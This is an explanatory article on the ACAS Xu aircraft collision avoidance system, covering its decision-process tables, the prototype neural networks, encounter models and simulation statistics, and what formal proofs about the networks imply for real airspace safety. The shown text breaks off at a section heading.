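# What proofs about the ACAS Xu neural networks say about safety in real airspace

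## What is ACAS Xu, and what lies between its neural networks and actual flight?

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic and recommends a climb, a descent or a turn when another aircraft seems about to come dangerously close. It belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded the family's development, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre in Massachusetts, has played a leading part in its design. Two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, issued the standard for ACAS Xu in 2020 as DO-386 and ED-275.

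ACAS Xu chooses its recommendations by looking up numbers in a large table. Before the standard appeared, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of that table, which was too large for onboard computers. Computer scientists who were learning to prove statements about neural networks needed a small example that was relevant to safety, and these networks became a standard example. It is harder to say what such a proof means for two real aircraft on converging courses, because their safety also depends on the table that the network imitates, the model of aircraft motion behind the table, the sensors, the pilot, and the traffic they meet.

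### The last layer of protection

Collision avoidance systems are for when other protections against collision have failed. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes these protections. The first is airspace design. For example, eastbound flights keep to odd altitudes and westbound flights to even ones. Air traffic controllers then give pilots instructions that keep aircraft apart, and near airfields without controllers, pilots watch for other aircraft themselves. A collision avoidance system works independently of the controllers and matters mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. The aircraft that carries the system is the *ownship*, and the aircraft it must avoid is the *intruder*. The system's output at any moment is an *advisory*, which may call for a manoeuvre or may be "clear of conflict", meaning that none is necessary.

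*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) begins its history with a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, which killed 128 people and led to the founding of the FAA. Airspace design and radar control improved, but airliners still collided with other aircraft, over San Diego in 1978 (144 deaths) and over Cerritos, California, in 1986 (82 deaths). Congress concluded that large aircraft needed their own onboard safety net. The result was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must now carry.

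TCAS is rule-based. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines to compute how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point. If both the time and the distance are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical space. It then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation. Engineers added many more rules to handle noisy sensors, slow pilots, and cases where an advisory has to become stronger or change direction.

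Katz and colleagues cite simulation studies in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and by about 62 when both did and both crews complied. Its weakness is that its rules consider only one expected course of events. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew received a TCAS advisory to climb and the other received one to descend. The first crew descended because a controller had told them to, and TCAS did not reverse the other aircraft's advisory when it should have. The rules are also hard to change. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report that the last revision, version 7.1, took nearly six years although it contained few changes. They also report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in their US monitoring data came during normal operations.

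### From rules to a table

The FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, in 2009. Its designers specify a *Markov decision process* (MDP) instead of writing the rules for choosing an advisory by hand. An MDP is a model of sequential choice with four parts: the possible states of the two aircraft, the available advisories, the probability of each next state given the present state and advisory, and the cost of each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and advisory. A computer solves the MDP and stores the result in a *score table*, with one number for every combination of state and advisory. The number is the predicted total cost of issuing that advisory now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

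In an early version for vertical manoeuvres, described in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) set the cost of a near collision at 1, of an alert at 0.01, of strengthening an advisory at 0.009 and of reversing it at 0.01, with a tiny reward for every second without an alert. They say they chose these values somewhat arbitrarily. Fifteen seconds into one simulated head-on encounter, the table gave a score of 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb. The system advised a descent because it had the lowest score, by a margin of 0.001. A second earlier or later, or with slightly different costs, it might have given no advisory.

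In flight, ACAS X does the lookup once per second. Because the sensors are imperfect, it keeps a set of possible states with a probability for each, averages their scores, and issues the advisory with the best average.

Airliners climb and descend well, so TCAS and its intended replacement, ACAS Xa, give only vertical advisories. Many unmanned aircraft do so less well, so ACAS Xu has fewer vertical advisories, with gentler rates, and compensates with horizontal advisories, which specify a rate of turn. Unmanned aircraft also have no pilot on board to spot a glider or an ultralight that carries no transponder (the radio device that sends an aircraft's altitude when another aircraft's system requests it). ACAS Xu accepts radar and camera data for such traffic, and *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of ACAS Xu* lists protection against these "non-cooperative" aircraft among the differences from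 TCAS. An unmanned aircraft can still have a pilot on the ground who responds to every advisory, and the study put sixteen active pilots of unmanned aircraft through scripted conflicts in a simulator.

### Near misses and risk ratios

Real collisions are too rare to count, so researchers count near misses. A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. The definition ignores the shape of the aircraft, so a simulator can treat each one as a point. Katz and colleagues estimate that less than one in ten NMACs is an actual collision.

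The usual measure of a system's benefit is its *risk ratio*, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, over the same encounters. A value below 1 means that the system helps on balance, although its advisories may still induce some NMACs that would not otherwise have happened. Holland and colleagues separated these induced NMACs from the ones the system failed to prevent, using simulations of an early version of ACAS Xa. Its risk ratio was 1.48%, against 3.60% for TCAS. Induced NMACs accounted for 0.81 percentage points of that 1.48%, or more than half of the remaining risk.

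A risk ratio is an average, whereas *formal verification* aims to prove mathematically that a precisely described system has a stated property in every case the assumptions allow. For a collision avoidance network, one such property is that it never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. A proof of this property rules out even a single violating input that a simulation of a million encounters might miss. It doesn't show how often the situation arises, and it doesn't cover anything outside its description of the system.

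### Three systems that share a name

Papers that mention "ACAS Xu" may mean any of three things.

One is the standardised system, specified in RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020), which runs to 1,935 pages and has a separate volume for the algorithms. The system uses tables, along with a good deal of other processing. ACAS X averages over possible states and adds costs during flight for matters that the MDP leaves out, such as a descent close to the ground. When several intruders are near, it combines the scores for each of them. ACAS Xu also has a second table for coordinating turns, because the right choice of turns depends on the geometry. Two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn the same way, such as right, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way to it.

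The prototype networks are much simpler. A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable numbers, or weights, which a computer tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. The inputs pass through layers of small units, which in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get *z*, then outputs max(0, *z*). The function the network computes is therefore made of flat pieces joined at creases, which makes exact proofs about it possible.

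The networks work from the seven quantities that also define a state in the horizontal MDP, as Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out:

- the distance between the aircraft
- the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the speed of the ownship
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation
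- the previous advisory.

The last two quantities, the previous advisory and the time, select which network runs. There are five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds), so there are 45 networks, one for each combination. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and returns five scores, one each for clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. When both aircraft stay at the same altitude, the time is always zero, so the system uses only five of the 45 networks.

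Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units, and together the networks need about a thousandth of the memory that the table needs. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) presents this saving as a way to fit the system into existing avionics, and reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. The networks are tiny by current AI standards, but researchers still use them to compare verification tools, as in *MUC-G4* (2025), which concerns faster proofs for compressed networks.

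HCAS (horizontal) and VCAS (vertical) are simplified, open-source collision avoidance systems that researchers modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. Anyone can recompute their tables and train new networks from them, which makes them convenient for experiments.

A result about one of the three systems does not automatically hold for another. Bak and Tran found simulated flights in which the prototype networks steer the ownship into a near collision, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. This leaves open whether the tables in DO-386 have the same flaw, since they are later tables with different code around them. Similarly, a proof that an HCAS network always turns in time gives no assurance about the prototype networks, which have different weights. To apply a result to another system, someone would have to show that the two systems give the same advisories in the situations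 that matter, or that they differ too little to affect the outcome.

### The layers from traffic data to airspace

Even within a single system, "correct" means something different at each of the layers listed in the table below. The *closed loop* in the sixth row is the cycle in which an advisory changes the ownship's motion and the new motion changes the next advisory. An *open-loop* property concerns a single network output, with no motion involved.

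| Layer | What it approximates | What a claim of correctness would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | The traffic that equipped aircraft will meet | The tracks are accurate, and their mix of aircraft and manoeuvres matches that of future flights |
| Encounter model | The close encounters in the recorded traffic, including kinds too rare to appear there often | Simulated encounters come up as often as their real counterparts |
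| MDP | The motion of two aircraft from one second to the next, and the priorities of the designers | The probabilities fit real motion, and the costs express what people want from the system |
| Score table | The exact solution of the MDP | Every stored score equals the expected cost within the MDP, up to a known error |
| Network | The score table | The network gives the table's advisory, or has a stated property, for every input in a stated set |
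| Closed loop | The flight of both aircraft while the advisories keep changing | No permitted starting situation leads to an NMAC under the assumed equations of motion |
| Equipped aircraft with sensors and pilot | The idealised closed loop, with real measurements, delays and reactions | Errors and delays stay within the limits that the closed-loop analysis assumed |
| Airspace | Nothing; the other layers stand in for it | NMACs are rare enough over all real encounters |

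The claims in the middle of the table can be proved or disproved mathematically, if the available computers can handle the calculation, because the score table, the network and the equations of motion are fully specified. The claims at the top and bottom are about the real world, so checking them requires measurement. They include whether an encounter model matches real traffic and whether remote pilots respond within five seconds, and the answers can change when the traffic does.

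A network that reproduces its score table perfectly also reproduces the table's mistakes. If the MDP leaves out some way that intruders really behave, no proof about the network will reveal the omission. However, a network may differ from the table at many points without harm if the scores there are nearly tied.

Researchers have studied the equipped aircraft less than its place in the chain would suggest. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, argues that validation has relied heavily on fast simulation of large sets of encounters and has given limited consideration to sensor errors and differences between pilots. Bak and Tran deliberately left both out, reasoning that a system should at least be safe under ideal conditions. That is fair when the aim is to find faults, but it helps less with a positive result, because a proof of safety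 under ideal conditions doesn't cover sensor errors or differences between pilots.

### Where the traffic data enter

The MDP mostly uses its own model of aircraft motion, which is much simpler than the encounter model's. The order of the rows is misleading on this point, because it suggests that each row shapes the next, from recorded traffic through the encounter model and the MDP down to the network.

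In the vertical system of 2011, an aircraft that is not following an advisory receives a random vertical acceleration every second, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 ft/s². That standard deviation is the model's only description of how an intruder may climb, level off or wander. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos assumed its value, though they note that it could be estimated from radar data. The horizontal logic of ACAS X also gives the intruder random accelerations around zero. The models are this simple because each added variable multiplies the number of states, and the table soon becomes too large to compute or store.

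The encounter model is far more detailed than the MDP. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) drew on 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites. The version used to test the 2011 system describes the start of an encounter with sixteen linked variables, including airspace class, aircraft type and airspeed, and then how turn and climb rates change over time. In a million head-on encounters that followed the MDP's assumptions, the table-based logic had 3 NMACs and TCAS had 169, more than fifty times as many. On encounters from the radar-based model, the table's best rate was about 875 per million, with about the same number of alerts, while the rate for TCAS was 11,300, roughly thirteen times as high. The table therefore kept a large advantage on encounters it had not been optimised for, though a good deal smaller than one would expect from the MDP alone. The two sets of encounters differ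 in several respects, so the change doesn't isolate the effect of modelling error.

Traffic data influence the final table through the people who tune it. Holland and colleagues describe fifteen months of work on ACAS Xa, in which the team went through nine rounds of computing a table, testing it on simulated and recorded encounters, and changing the costs in the MDP to address the problems they found. The encounters themselves were never an input to the optimisation. The first three tables gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind that force a crew to climb or descend. The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that grew with the change in vertical rate that an advisory required. By the ninth round, there were 28% fewer disruptive alerts than with TCAS.

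This kind of tuning can fix only the faults that tests reveal, and it can't fix all of those. During approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, the 2012 version of ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues traced the excess to the MDP, which did not represent such approaches explicitly. Because it modelled accelerations as random, it treated two aircraft flying side by side towards neighbouring runways as if they might swerve into each other at any moment. The developers eventually optimised a separate table for these approaches, ACAS Xo.

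## How do encounter models represent real air traffic?

A simulation tests a collision avoidance system only on the encounters it contains. Near misses are so rare that recorded traffic contains too few of them, so researchers fit a probability model to recorded flights and use it to generate millions of new encounters. Many US safety studies, and the committees that write the standards, use encounter models from MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

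*Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (2009), by Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, compares the Lincoln models with earlier ones. The research organisation MITRE built the first in 1984 to test TCAS, using 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites. That model described only vertical motion. Later models added horizontal motion but allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre in each dimension. Radar tracks showed that real aircraft often manoeuvre several times during an encounter, so the Lincoln models let turn and climb rates change every second.

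### From radar tracks to encounters

*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) gives the fullest account of the method. The team used data that an Air Force squadron in Utah collected from more than 120 civil and military radars across the United States between December 2007 and August 2008. The data cover about 21.2 million flight hours by aircraft with an individual transponder code, which generally means that air traffic controllers are handling them. Another 2.9 million hours come from aircraft transmitting the code 1200, which pilots use when they fly under visual flight rules (VFR) and look out for other traffic themselves.

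Software joined the radar returns into tracks and searched for pairs of aircraft that came close enough for TCAS, roughly, to treat one as a threat to the other. This coarse search found 5,156,995 pairs, and stricter tests of distance and data quality left 943,386. The team then set aside the pairs in which both aircraft were flying under VFR, since those belong in a different model. From the remaining 599,794 it removed 51,984 encounters in special-use airspace, 125,003 formation flights and 10,940 approaches to parallel runways. That left 411,867 encounters. (The slightly higher figure of 427,367, given earlier, is the one in the 2009 overview.)

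The team left out formation flights and parallel approaches because pilots in these situations fly close together on purpose. Studying the excess advisories on parallel approaches that led to ACAS Xo therefore requires data from outside the model.

Each radar detects an aircraft once every 5 to 12 seconds, and transponders report altitude in steps of 100 ft. The team therefore deleted impossible jumps, such as those implying ground speeds above 800 knots, smoothed each track, and interpolated it to one position per second. Because of the 100 ft steps, altitude needed heavier smoothing than horizontal position. This smoothing also makes real changes in climb rate look smaller if they last only a few seconds.

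### Learning the probabilities

The model has sixteen variables. Four describe the moment of closest approach: the horizontal and vertical miss distances, the angle between the two headings, and whether the other aircraft is ahead or behind. Two give the altitude layer and the airspace class. The other ten are five for each aircraft: its category (individual transponder code or 1200), airspeed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate.

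The team sorted the values of each variable into bins. Vertical rate, for example, has nine bins, and the middle one runs from a descent of 400 ft/min to a climb of 400 ft/min. The bins still allow about 450 billion combinations, roughly a million times the number of recorded encounters, so the team could not estimate the probability of each combination by counting.

A *Bayesian network* avoids this problem by specifying which variables depend directly on which others. Each variable needs only a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables it depends on. In the Lincoln model, airspace class depends directly only on altitude layer. The row for the lowest layer, 1,000 to 3,000 ft above the ground, contains 197,960 encounters, of which 22,504 were in Class B airspace, around the busiest airports. The team adds 1 to each of the four counts in the row so that no class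 has a probability of zero. The probability of Class B in that layer is therefore (22,504 + 1) / (197,960 + 4), or 11.4%.

A computer search chose the dependencies by scoring candidate networks. The score rewards a good fit to the data and penalises complexity that the data can't support. There are far too many possible networks to try them all, so the search kept the best one it found.

A second network, a *dynamic Bayesian network*, gives the probability of each turn rate and vertical rate in the next second, given the current ones. In the lowest layer, the table for the higher of the two aircraft has 7,724,900 one-second steps that begin in the middle vertical-rate bin. The aircraft left that bin in 26,141 of them, or about 0.34% per second. Over the 49 steps of a simulated encounter, an aircraft that starts roughly level has about a 15% chance of beginning a faster climb or descent.

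To generate an encounter, software draws an altitude layer, then an airspace class given that layer, and so on through the first network. It then uses the second network to draw turn and vertical rates for 50 seconds of flight. It computes the two paths separately, then shifts and rotates them so that the aircraft pass each other at the angle and miss distances already drawn. The aircraft are normally closest 40 seconds after the start, which gives a collision avoidance system time to act.

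Within each bin the software picks a value at random, except that a bin containing zero always gives zero. It therefore simulates an aircraft climbing at 300 ft/min as flying level. In 40 seconds the real aircraft would have gained 200 ft, twice the vertical limit for an NMAC. The simulated miss distance is still realistic because the software draws it separately, but the slow drift that led to it is missing.

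### Correlated and uncorrelated encounters

The model described so far is *correlated*. It covers encounters between two aircraft with transponders, at least one of which is in contact with air traffic control. A controller will probably notice the conflict and tell a pilot to turn or climb before any collision avoidance system reacts. This makes the two paths statistically related, so the model has to generate them together.

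In an *uncorrelated* encounter, no controller has intervened, and the aircraft come close to each other by chance. Either both are flying under VFR, or at least one has no transponder. The modeller can therefore generate each path independently and combine them afterwards. This needs much less data, since any VFR flight is useful, whether or not it came near another aircraft. Version 1.0 of the uncorrelated model used 74,000 flight hours from one week in December 2007 and one in June 2008.

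Uncorrelated encounters are especially important for ACAS Xu, which has to avoid aircraft without transponders. They are also the hardest to record, because radar gives the horizontal position of these aircraft but not their altitude, and it is difficult to tell them from clutter. MIT Lincoln Laboratory used VFR aircraft with transponders as a substitute. Its *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008) reports that a comparison with radar-only tracks supported this substitution for conventional aircraft that resemble VFR traffic.

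The substitute doesn't work for gliders, balloons and most ultralights, which fly differently. For these, Kochenderfer and colleagues mostly used satellite-navigation tracks that pilots had uploaded to websites, often for competitions. They acknowledge that competition flights may not be typical, but say the tracks closely match the expected cruising speeds and sink rates of each type. They also note that pilots chose which flights to upload, so the tracks don't show how many of these aircraft are in the air at a given place. The model can therefore describe how a paraglider moves, but it can't give the chance of meeting one.

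MIT Lincoln Laboratory and its partners have since added models for other kinds of traffic. The table below draws on the laboratory's *Airspace Encounter Models Overview* and the reports on individual models.

| Model | What it covers | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated (2008, updated 2018) | Two aircraft with transponders, at least one under air traffic control | Nine months of US radar data for version 1.0 |
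| Uncorrelated conventional (2008, updated 2013) | VFR aircraft, and similar aircraft without transponders | Two weeks of US radar data for version 1.0 |
| Unconventional (2009) | Nine types, including gliders, paragliders, balloons and skydivers | More than 96,000 tracks, mostly from pilots' own receivers |
| Due regard (2013) | Aircraft over the ocean that keep clear of controlled traffic without a controller's help | 10,579 hours of tracks with one position a minute |
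| Recreational drones (2016) | Small drones flown by hobbyists | Flight logs that hobbyists uploaded |
| Small commercial drones (2020) | Work such as inspecting long stretches of infrastructure | Open-source maps of places such drones would visit |
| Terminal area (2022) | One aircraft flying straight in or out of an airport, and another nearby | Radar data from 2015, and aircraft position broadcasts from 2019–20 |

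Unlike the other models, the small-drone model in *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling* (Weinert, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) generates flight paths from maps and assumptions about what commercial drones will be doing. The Bayesian networks start from recorded flights.

### Estimating the probability of a near miss

The simplest estimate is a *Monte Carlo* one: generate *N* encounters at random, simulate each, and count the NMACs.

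P(NMAC | encounter) ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *Iᵢ*

Here *Iᵢ* is 1 if encounter *i* ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise. The risk ratio is the estimated probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the estimate without it. Multiplying either probability by the number of encounters per flight hour gives the number of NMACs per flight hour. Lincoln's radar data contain about one encounter for every 45 to 50 flight hours under air traffic control, averaged over the whole country.

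Most simulated encounters are harmless, so researchers learn little from most of the simulations. *Importance sampling* draws dangerous encounters more often and corrects for this by giving each encounter a weight. The weight, *wᵢ*, is the encounter's probability in the encounter model divided by its probability in the distribution used for sampling.

P(NMAC | encounter) ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *wᵢIᵢ*

Suppose that 1% of encounters in a model are close, meaning that the aircraft would pass very near each other if neither took avoiding action, and that the other 99% are wide. The system fails to prevent an NMAC in 5% of the close encounters and causes one in 0.02% of the wide ones. The true probability of an NMAC is then 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0002, or 0.000698. The table shows the expected results of 10,000 simulations with each method, if importance sampling draws close and wide encounters equally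 often.

| | Close encounters | Wide encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling: number drawn | 100 | 9,900 |
| Direct sampling: NMACs | 5 | about 2 |
| Importance sampling: number drawn | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Importance sampling: NMACs | 250 | 1 |
| Importance sampling: weight of each | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |

Direct sampling gives an NMAC probability of about 7 / 10,000, or 0.0007. Importance sampling gives (250 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 10,000, or 0.000698. Counting the 251 NMACs without the weights would give 0.0251, which is about 36 times too high.

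Both methods are right on average, but their estimates differ in how much they vary between runs. Importance sampling cuts the typical error from about 45% to 6% for NMACs in close encounters, but only from 38% to 29% for the total. The total improves less because a single NMAC in a wide encounter makes up more than a quarter of the importance-sampling estimate. A run with no such NMACs, or with two, would give quite a different answer.

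Induced NMACs can begin in encounters that look harmless, and they made up more than half of the remaining risk in the early tests of ACAS Xa. Kochenderfer and colleagues stress that a study therefore needs some encounters that are not NMACs at the outset. As an example for TCAS studies, they suggest drawing a horizontal miss distance below 500 ft in 95% of cases and a wider one in the other 5%. About 17% of the sampled encounters would then be NMACs if no aircraft manoeuvred. Katz and colleagues warn that a good sampling distribution can be hard to choose, and they describe the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the distribution over several rounds of simulation.

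### How good is the evidence?

Running more simulations reduces the random error in these estimates, but not errors in the encounter model itself. Lincoln's team checked version 1.0 by comparing radar and simulated encounters on features that were not among the model's variables. Aircraft crossed each other's altitude in 12.46% of the radar encounters and in 11.42% of 10,000 simulated ones. Encounters in which the aircraft were already close 40 seconds before closest approach, which are difficult for TCAS, made up 0.34% of the radar data and 0.56% of the simulations. The team concluded that the model produces realistic encounters.

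The figures are close enough to rule out a gross error. But with 10,000 samples, both gaps are about three times what chance would typically produce, so the model distorts these features somewhat. It generates the slow, difficult encounters about 65% too often, which would probably make a system look slightly worse than it is. The comparison used the same radar data the team had fitted the model to, so it doesn't test how well the model predicts traffic in another year or country.

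Data are thinnest for extreme manoeuvres. The table for the lowest layer has 7.7 million steps that begin in near-level flight but only 5,185 that begin in a climb of 3,000 to 5,000 ft/min, about as many as a hundred encounters would provide. The team deleted vertical rates above 5,000 ft/min as errors, so the model never produces them. When an event is missing from the data, its probability comes entirely from the rule of adding 1 to each count. For example, the radar data contain no encounters between 10,000 and 18,000 ft in Class D airspace, which surrounds smaller airports with control towers, but the model gives this a probability of about 1 in 28,000. Kochenderfer and colleagues showed that the probabilities had almost stopped changing by the time they had used all nine months of data. This is good evidence that the common entries are stable, but a rare event that never occurred in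 those months could not have affected this result.

Some errors cancel in a risk ratio, because the runs with and without the system use the same encounters. If a model makes every kind of NMAC twice as common as it should be, the ratio stays the same. But an error in the mix of encounters doesn't cancel. Suppose a system prevents 99% of NMACs with intruders that fly straight and 80% of those with intruders that turn. If turning intruders account for 10% of the NMACs that would happen without the system, the risk ratio is 2.9%. If they account for 30%, it is 6.7%.

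The mix of air traffic changes with altitude. In *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, Underhill and Weinert (2021) study which models suit aircraft below 5,000 ft and whether helicopters need their own. They note that the original models were for flight more than 500 ft above the ground. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's drone delivery service point out that patrol helicopters and hobbyists' paramotors turn more often than aircraft cruising at high altitude. Amazon's drones can detect such traffic reliably only within a kilometre, which leaves seconds to react. The team too had to judge its avoidance methods by risk ratios over simulated encounters.

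The correlated model doesn't represent the standard routes aircraft follow into and out of airports, so Weinert, Underhill and colleagues (2022) built a separate model for the airspace around them in *Correlated Bayesian Model of Aircraft Encounters in the Terminal Area*. Their two sources of data have different gaps. Airport radars recorded nothing usable at Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands more than 50 nautical miles from the nearest such radar. A network of volunteers' receivers provided hundreds of flight hours at Martha's Vineyard, but it picks up only aircraft that broadcast their own position. The team trained a model on each source to see how much the gaps mattered. The work didn't cover operations in Class B airspace, the busiest and most complex.

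Some kinds of encounter have no suitable data. Griffith, Edwards and colleagues (2013), in *Due Regard Encounter Model Version 1.0*, found that no existing model covered two controlled aircraft meeting over the ocean, because the available tracks were too coarse to show such encounters. They advised anyone who needed to model these encounters to rely on their best assumptions and borrow from similar models. The Lincoln catalogue has a question mark against every pairing that involves air taxis. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues accept that modellers must use expert knowledge where new aircraft have produced too little data. That is reasonable, since the alternative is not to test at all, but the results of even a million simulated encounters are then no more reliable than the experts' assumptions.

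The 2008 data included almost no unmanned aircraft. The team expected the correlated model to remain suitable if controllers treat unmanned aircraft exactly as they treat manned ones, and warned that it would need adjusting otherwise. The team also described how to replace one aircraft's flight characteristics with those of a particular drone, and was preparing such a version for the Global Hawk, a large military drone. This corrects how the drone flies in the model, but controllers and other pilots may not act around a drone as they did around the aircraft in the recordings.

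Some of the recorded aircraft must also have been following advisories from TCAS, an earlier collision avoidance system, but the radar data didn't show which ones carried it. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected no significant bias from this, partly because US crews followed relatively few advisories and partly because pilots often avoid each other by sight anyway. But a pilot who sees another aircraft and turns away increases the recorded miss distance, and a drone has no pilot on board to do this. Simulations based on those tracks may therefore underestimate how often a drone would have an NMAC without its collision avoidance system. A later European version of the model, with radar data from 2015 to 2018, removed the effect of TCAS wherever the aircraft had transmitted a record of its advisory.

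In its roadmap for the Lincoln models, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2023) reports that their mathematics has stayed the same since 2008, mainly because the standards committees trust it and can understand it. People can read a table of conditional probabilities and question any entry, which is much harder with a neural network. The roadmap gave priority to the airspace around the busiest airports, which the terminal model had left out.

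### Why a network proof contains no frequencies

These weaknesses don't affect proofs of open-loop properties, which use no traffic data and so remain valid when traffic changes. But without traffic data, such a proof also can't show how often the situation it covers arises in encounters.

The same is true when a verification tool finds a violation. The tool returns an input for which the network gives the wrong advisory, but this doesn't show whether any aircraft will ever be in that position. A single exact combination of distances, angles and speeds has almost no chance of occurring, so the risk depends on how large the surrounding region of wrong advisories is and how often flights pass through it. A researcher could estimate this by simulating encounters and counting the seconds that aircraft spend in the region. The estimate would depend on the encounter model and its gaps, and on the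 network's earlier advisories, which help determine where the ownship goes.

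## In what sense is the score table optimal, and has it been proved safe?

A score table is optimal if it gives the lowest expected cost in its designers' model. Expected cost is an average, so an optimal table can still allow some collisions, even within the model. Researchers have also checked ACAS X tables against a stricter standard, under which an advisory must rule out an NMAC. Billions of entries failed although a provably safe advisory was available.

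### The decision problem for turns

The horizontal MDP, as Katz and colleagues describe it, has the same seven state variables as the prototype networks, including the time *τ* until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The prototype table scores the same five advisories.

In each one-second step, the model moves both aircraft along their headings, turns the ownship at the advised rate if the pilot is complying, and gives the intruder a random acceleration. It then calculates the new range (the distance between the aircraft), bearing (the intruder's direction from the ownship) and relative heading, and subtracts one second from *τ*. An NMAC occurs if the range is below 500 ft once *τ* reaches zero.

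In the model, a pilot who has not yet responded to an advisory has the same chance of responding in each second, so the delay follows a geometric distribution. von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt the early vertical system and used a chance of one in six for a first advisory. The average delay is then five seconds, but about 16% of pilots still haven't responded after ten. An earlier version of the logic was designed on the assumption that every pilot responds in the same predictable way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can suffer when real pilots respond differently.

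As in the vertical system, the penalty is large for an NMAC and smaller for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

### Working backwards in time

The score Q of advisory *a* in state *s* is its immediate cost C plus the average cost of what follows, assuming that the system always chooses the best advisory from then on:

Q(*s*, *a*) = C(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min Q(*s′*, *a′*)

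The sum is over every possible next state *s′*, and the minimum is over every advisory *a′* available in that state. Q appears on both sides, but the scores on the right are for one second later, so a computer can start when no time is left and work backwards one second at a time. This method is called *dynamic programming*.

The calculation is easier to follow in an invented example that uses altitude instead of turns, because a turn changes range, bearing and heading together. Altitude is divided into cells, and *x* is the number of cells by which the ownship is above the intruder. Every second, random motion changes *x* by −1, 0 or +1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The pilot responds immediately, so each second of a climb advisory also adds 1 to *x*, and each second of a descend advisory subtracts 1. The aircraft collide if *x* is 0 when time runs out. The penalty is 1 for a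 collision and 0.1 for each second of an advisory.

| Time left | *x* | No advisory | Climb | Descend | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Climb or descend |
| 1 second | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Climb |
| 1 second | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | No advisory |
| 2 seconds | 0 | 0.225 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 | No advisory |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 0.1375 | 0.125 | 0.325 | Climb |
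| 2 seconds | 2 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.2375 | No advisory |

Negative values of *x* give the same scores with climb and descend swapped. With one second left and *x* = 0, the aircraft collide with probability 1/2 if there is no advisory, so the score is 0.50. A climb moves the ownship up one cell, and the aircraft then collide only if random motion cancels the climb, which happens with probability 1/4. The score for a climb is therefore 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35.

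The scores for two seconds use the best scores for one second. If *x* = 0 and the system gives no advisory, *x* stays at 0 with probability 1/2 and moves to 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each. The score for waiting is 1/2 × 0.35 + 1/4 × 0.10 + 1/4 × 0.10 = 0.225. An immediate climb scores 0.2375, so waiting is better.

Waiting is the optimal choice here, although climbing at once is safer. Waiting leads to a collision 12.5% of the time, against 6.25% for climbing at once. But climbing at once raises the average advisory time from 1 second to 1.75. At a penalty of 0.1 per second, the extra advisories add 0.075, which is more than the 0.0625 removed by having fewer collisions.

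### Approximations in the real table

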